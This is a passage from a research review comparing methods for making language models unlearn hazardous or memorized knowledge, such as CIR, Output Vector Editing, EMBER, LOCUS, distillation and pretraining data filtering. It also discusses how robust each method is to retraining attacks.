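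Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with WMDP questions, and stopped when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They allowed two rival methods, gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, a rise of 3%. After retraining on other facts from the same field, CIR had reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the better rival in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. These ratios are so large mainly because the rivals barely reduced accuracy. A version of CIR without any training on harmless text had an accuracy after retraining of 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity, where guessing would give 25%. The full method did better.

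Across 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang also noticed that forgetting survived retraining if it occurred before the loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1%, but was mostly reversible if it occurred afterwards. They think this is because later updates damage general representations, which retraining on any related text can repair. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that unlearning can damage stock phrases more than the names that follow them. But Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held, so it needs testing on new models.

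CIR takes about two seconds per fact on one GPU, but someone has to write clean sentences for every fact. The knowledge may also survive in other languages. An ordinary update against the English sentence about Paris acted 54% as strongly on the German version but only 16% as strongly on the Russian one. The method also assumes that common representations are harmless. This assumption would fail for a tendency such as deceptiveness, which might show up in all kinds of text.

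### Changing what a neuron writes

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, have a narrower aim, which is to stop a model from reciting a known passage. They write an MLP layer's output as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, v_i$$

The activation $a_i$ is how strongly neuron $i$ fires on the input $h$, and $v_i$ is the neuron's output weight vector. Zero ablation sets $a_i$ to zero, which removes everything the neuron adds. Output Vector Editing keeps $a_i$ and replaces $v_i$ with a new vector $v_i'$, which changes the layer's output by $a_i(v_i' - v_i)$.

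The opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a", continues with "single". Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on this text, and its output weights add 1.0 to the logit of "single" and 0.5 to that of "married" per unit of activation. The neuron then contributes 2.0 to "single" and 1.0 to "married". Ablation reduces both contributions to zero. An edit could instead change the weight for "single" to −1.5 and keep the weight for "married", so that the contributions become −3.0 and 1.0. The neuron would still fire in the same contexts, but it would suppress the word it used to promote.

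The edit cannot change one word's logit alone, because a vector with 4,096 entries cannot set some 50,000 logits independently. The method aims to make the neuron oppose the word 20 times as strongly as it originally supported it, but the closest fit achieves only a fraction $c$ of the intended change. This multiplies the original support by $1 - 21c$. At $c = 0.02$, 58% of the support remains, while at $c = 0.2$ it becomes opposition 3.2 times as strong. Because $c$ depends on the word, the method searches the passage for words where the edit will work well.

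Researchers tested Output Vector Editing on 634 passages of 20 tokens that OLMo-7B could recite. After at most five edits per passage, the model still reproduced 24% of them, exactly or approximately, in at least one of 21 attempts. Zeroing the same neurons left 72% recoverable. REVS, an earlier method, left 32% recoverable and needed about 376 edits per passage, but it left fewer passages recoverable than Output Vector Editing on the three other models tested. Output Vector Editing also made 19% of previously correct predictions wrong in other contexts that called for the same words, compared with 4% for REVS. When the researchers kept the edits for 100 passages in the model at once, its average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 16.6 to 69.5.

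Neither ablation nor editing avoids compensation by later layers. Suppose a later component normally cancels 70% of what the neuron adds to "single". It might respond in both directions, or it might be a ReLU neuron that can only subtract:

| Neuron | Its contribution | Total, if the later component responds both ways | Total, if it can only subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
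| Ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited | −3.0 | −0.9 | −3.0 |

Editing has a larger effect than ablation in both cases because the initial change is larger. If the later component responds both ways, compensation still reduces the effect of the edit from 5.0 to 1.5. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found roughly this kind of response when it moved neurons to opposite values, though on a different task. A backup component could also begin to promote "single" after either change. Hakimi and colleagues compared the models' generated text, which cannot show whether any of this happened.

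Between 84% and 91% of the edits fall in the last eight of OLMo-7B's 32 layers. Few components come after them that could compensate, but Guo and colleagues' results suggest that edits so close to the output would be easy to reverse by retraining. The recovery tests all start from the original prompt and involve no retraining. Hakimi and colleagues rightly claim only to suppress the passages.

### Editing the starting vectors of words

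Even a perfect edit to the MLP layers leaves the embeddings unchanged. These are the vectors with which each token enters the residual stream, so a token such as "Hogwarts" may carry information about Harry Potter before any layer has acted. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) proposes EMBER, which removes this information and can be combined with methods that edit MLPs.

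EMBER collects 300 sentences about the concept and 300 about other things, and approximates the embedding of each token in them as a weighted sum of shared directions $z_i$. Only 1% of the tokens may use any one direction. It keeps the directions that belong mainly to tokens from the concept's sentences, and a language model checks that those tokens fit the concept. It then changes the embedding $e_t$ of each affected token to

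$$e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

where $F$ is the set of concept directions and $Y_{i,t}$ is the weight of direction $i$ in token $t$. With $\delta = 1$, the edit subtracts exactly the part assigned to the concept. Larger values often worked better, although they leave some of that part behind with its sign reversed, and a probe might still read it.

Across 18 concepts, Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 84% of multiple-choice questions correctly. EMBER alone lowered this to 46% by editing the embeddings of at most 174 tokens per concept. Replacing the same embeddings with the average embedding lowered accuracy only to 70%. The direction of the edit also matters, since adding random noise of the same size as EMBER's edits lowered accuracy only to 77%.

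The largest gains came after retraining on paragraphs about the concept. Accuracy returned to 70% after RMU alone and to 47% after RMU with EMBER. For CRISP, which trains a model to suppress features found by a sparse autoencoder, the figures were 76% alone and 52% with EMBER. After Suslik and colleagues' complete method, which also removes concept directions from the MLP weights, accuracy returned to only 35%. The retraining paragraphs could have taught the model some of the answers.

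The edit may also work by preventing the model from recognizing the concept. If the embedding of "Hogwarts" no longer identifies the school, MLP layers that store facts about it will not receive the input that triggers them, even though their weights could be unchanged. Restoring the original embeddings after unlearning would test how much of the gain depends on this. Suslik and colleagues mention a related attack on models that start with one shared matrix for embedding and unembedding. Because EMBER edits only the embedding, an attacker could replace it with the intact unembedding. The concept may also remain accessible through words in other languages.

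### Removing a direction from selected components

Das and Roy use interventions to choose components, then limit the edit to particular directions within them. Their method, LOCUS, pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. It copies a component's activation from the harmless run into the hazardous run and measures how far the correct answer's lead over the other options falls. It also copies the activation from the hazardous run into the harmless run and measures how far the lead rises. LOCUS combines the two measurements into a score and keeps the top 20% of layers, then repeats the selection for the attention and MLP blocks inside them, and finally for individual weight matrices.

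For each selected matrix $W$, LOCUS finds the main directions in which the inputs differ between paired questions, and takes out whatever overlaps with the directions that ordinary text uses. If the columns of $Q$ are the directions that remain, the new matrix is

$$W' = W(I - \lambda QQ^\top)$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the matrix can no longer read those directions. This builds concept erasure into the weights, but other components can still read the information, as they can when only a copy of the residual stream is scrubbed. LOCUS therefore adds 100 steps of training against the hazardous answers. It removes the part of each update that would most affect ordinary text, then changes only the 1% of weights in the selected matrices that seem most relevant.

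LOCUS lowered Qwen3-8B's average score on hazardous questions from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its performance on other tests. Gradient ascent on all the weights lowered the score to a similar 39.8%, but the model kept only 87.4% of its other performance. LOCUS was also selective, since unlearning biology lowered the biology score by 27 points and the cybersecurity score by half a point.

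However, the paired questions differ in whether they have a dangerous purpose, so some of the directions could represent danger instead of the facts needed to answer. Removing those directions might stop the model from answering dangerous questions but leave the facts in the weights. In that case, the partial recovery that Das and Roy observed after retraining would be unsurprising.

### Whether the location matters

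The dispute over location began in 2023, when Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that they could change a fact by editing weights other than the ones where standard methods located it (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*). Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied the same question for unlearning, using methods that update only the weights credited with the target knowledge (*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*). They concluded that changing those particular weights was not what made unlearning succeed. This could mean that location is unimportant, or that the methods for finding it are poor.

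In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by choosing in advance which weights would store the knowledge. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's text update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups, and measured how well the size and direction of each weight's change during unlearning distinguished the weights that held those groups' details from the rest. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

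None of the three existing methods did much better than chance on email addresses in the smaller model. The best, SimNPO, scored 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses well. When the researchers gave a simple method, gradient difference, the true locations, it scored 0.915 and leaked the fewest addresses after retraining on other people's details. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted this retraining attack as well as gradient difference did.

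This is encouraging for targeted unlearning, but it does not isolate the effect of location, because SimNPO and gradient difference have different objectives. A better control would apply gradient difference to a random set of weights of the same size. The low scores are also weak evidence about methods that choose layers, because Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's weights at random through most of the network, and ordinary training may not store facts this way. With the weights scattered, a method that chose layers could do no better than chance, and a method would have had to single out individual weights to improve on that.

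*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) studies weights that acquired their role in ordinary training. It identifies "concept vectors", which are parameter vectors that encode particular concepts, in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks.

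Das and Roy ran the control that Boglioni and colleagues' main comparison lacks, but they measured how far scores fell, not how readily they returned. They applied the same intervention to the components that LOCUS had selected and to an equal number of random ones. The selected components generally produced more forgetting when there were few of them, and the advantage shrank as the number grew. Guo and colleagues did compare recovery, and found that unlearning was more durable after training lookup layers than after training randomly chosen components. Their experiment is therefore the best evidence here that location affects durability, although it covers only one kind of fact.

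These findings conflict less than they seem to. A developer can suppress an answer at many points between the stored fact and the output, so the choice of weights matters little when the only test is whether the answer disappears. Location should matter more when the answer must also stay suppressed after retraining, but few studies have tested that with a fair control.

### How self-repair could mislead the search

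Self-repair can also distort the results when a method ranks components by the effect of intervening on them. At the rate of repair McGrath and colleagues found in middle layers, ablating a layer that adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit lowers that logit by only about 0.6. Ablating a late layer that adds 0.8 lowers it by the full 0.8 if no later layer compensates, so the late layer ranks higher. Such reversals would push the search towards the late layers, where Guo and colleagues found edits to be least durable.

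LOCUS can make this error because later layers can respond when it copies an activation. If self-repair pushes a layer out of the top 20%, LOCUS excludes that layer and everything inside it from the search. Copying activations into the harmless run helps with backups, because no answer is missing there for them to replace, but not with erasers, which would subtract more as soon as the answer's signal appeared.

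The other methods are less vulnerable. Guo and colleagues' probes don't use ablation. For their second set of facts, they used path patching, which changes the signal along one path between two components, so compensation by other routes is less likely to interfere. Hakimi and colleagues select neurons based on what they write in the intact model, and EMBER works from the embeddings.

Nobody appears to have measured how much self-repair distorts the choice of weights for unlearning. A researcher could rank components twice, once letting later layers respond and once holding them at their original outputs, then unlearn using each ranking and compare how much knowledge retraining restores. If the two rankings were nearly the same, self-repair would be a minor concern when choosing weights.

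### Training new weights instead

Developers can avoid searching for where knowledge is stored by producing new weights that never held it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues first trained a model that had learned unwanted material to imitate one that never had. A short period of further training brought the old abilities back, which showed that changing a model's behaviour doesn't guarantee that its knowledge is gone. They then trained a model with fresh, random weights on the outputs of an unlearned model. It learned the behaviour without the hidden abilities, because knowledge that never affects the outputs can't reach the new weights.

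Training from random weights takes a lot of computing power, so they also tried adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model and training the copy to match the unlearned model's outputs. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the damage then takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing power. Those results come from small language and arithmetic tasks, although the method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

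How well distillation works depends on how little of the unlearned knowledge remains in the first model's outputs. If unlearning leaves the right answer slightly more probable than the wrong ones, the new model can learn that difference. It will also copy faults, such as the gibberish that RMU models tend to produce on hazardous subjects.

Filtering the training data removes the need for unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods could withstand. Filtering caused no measured loss of other abilities. The models have no suppressed knowledge for retraining to recover, so an attacker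 has to teach them the material.

The main drawback of filtering is that it has to be done before training. A company can use it to exclude a subject it already considers dangerous, but not to remove a person's address from a finished model, and Boglioni and colleagues describe retraining a large model for that purpose as infeasible. By comparison, CIR processed its 112 biology facts in about four minutes, and Das and Roy report that LOCUS takes about one thirty-fourth as long as retraining all the model's parameters. Filters also miss some documents they should remove and discard harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model that has never learned the material can still use it when a prompt or a search tool supplies it.
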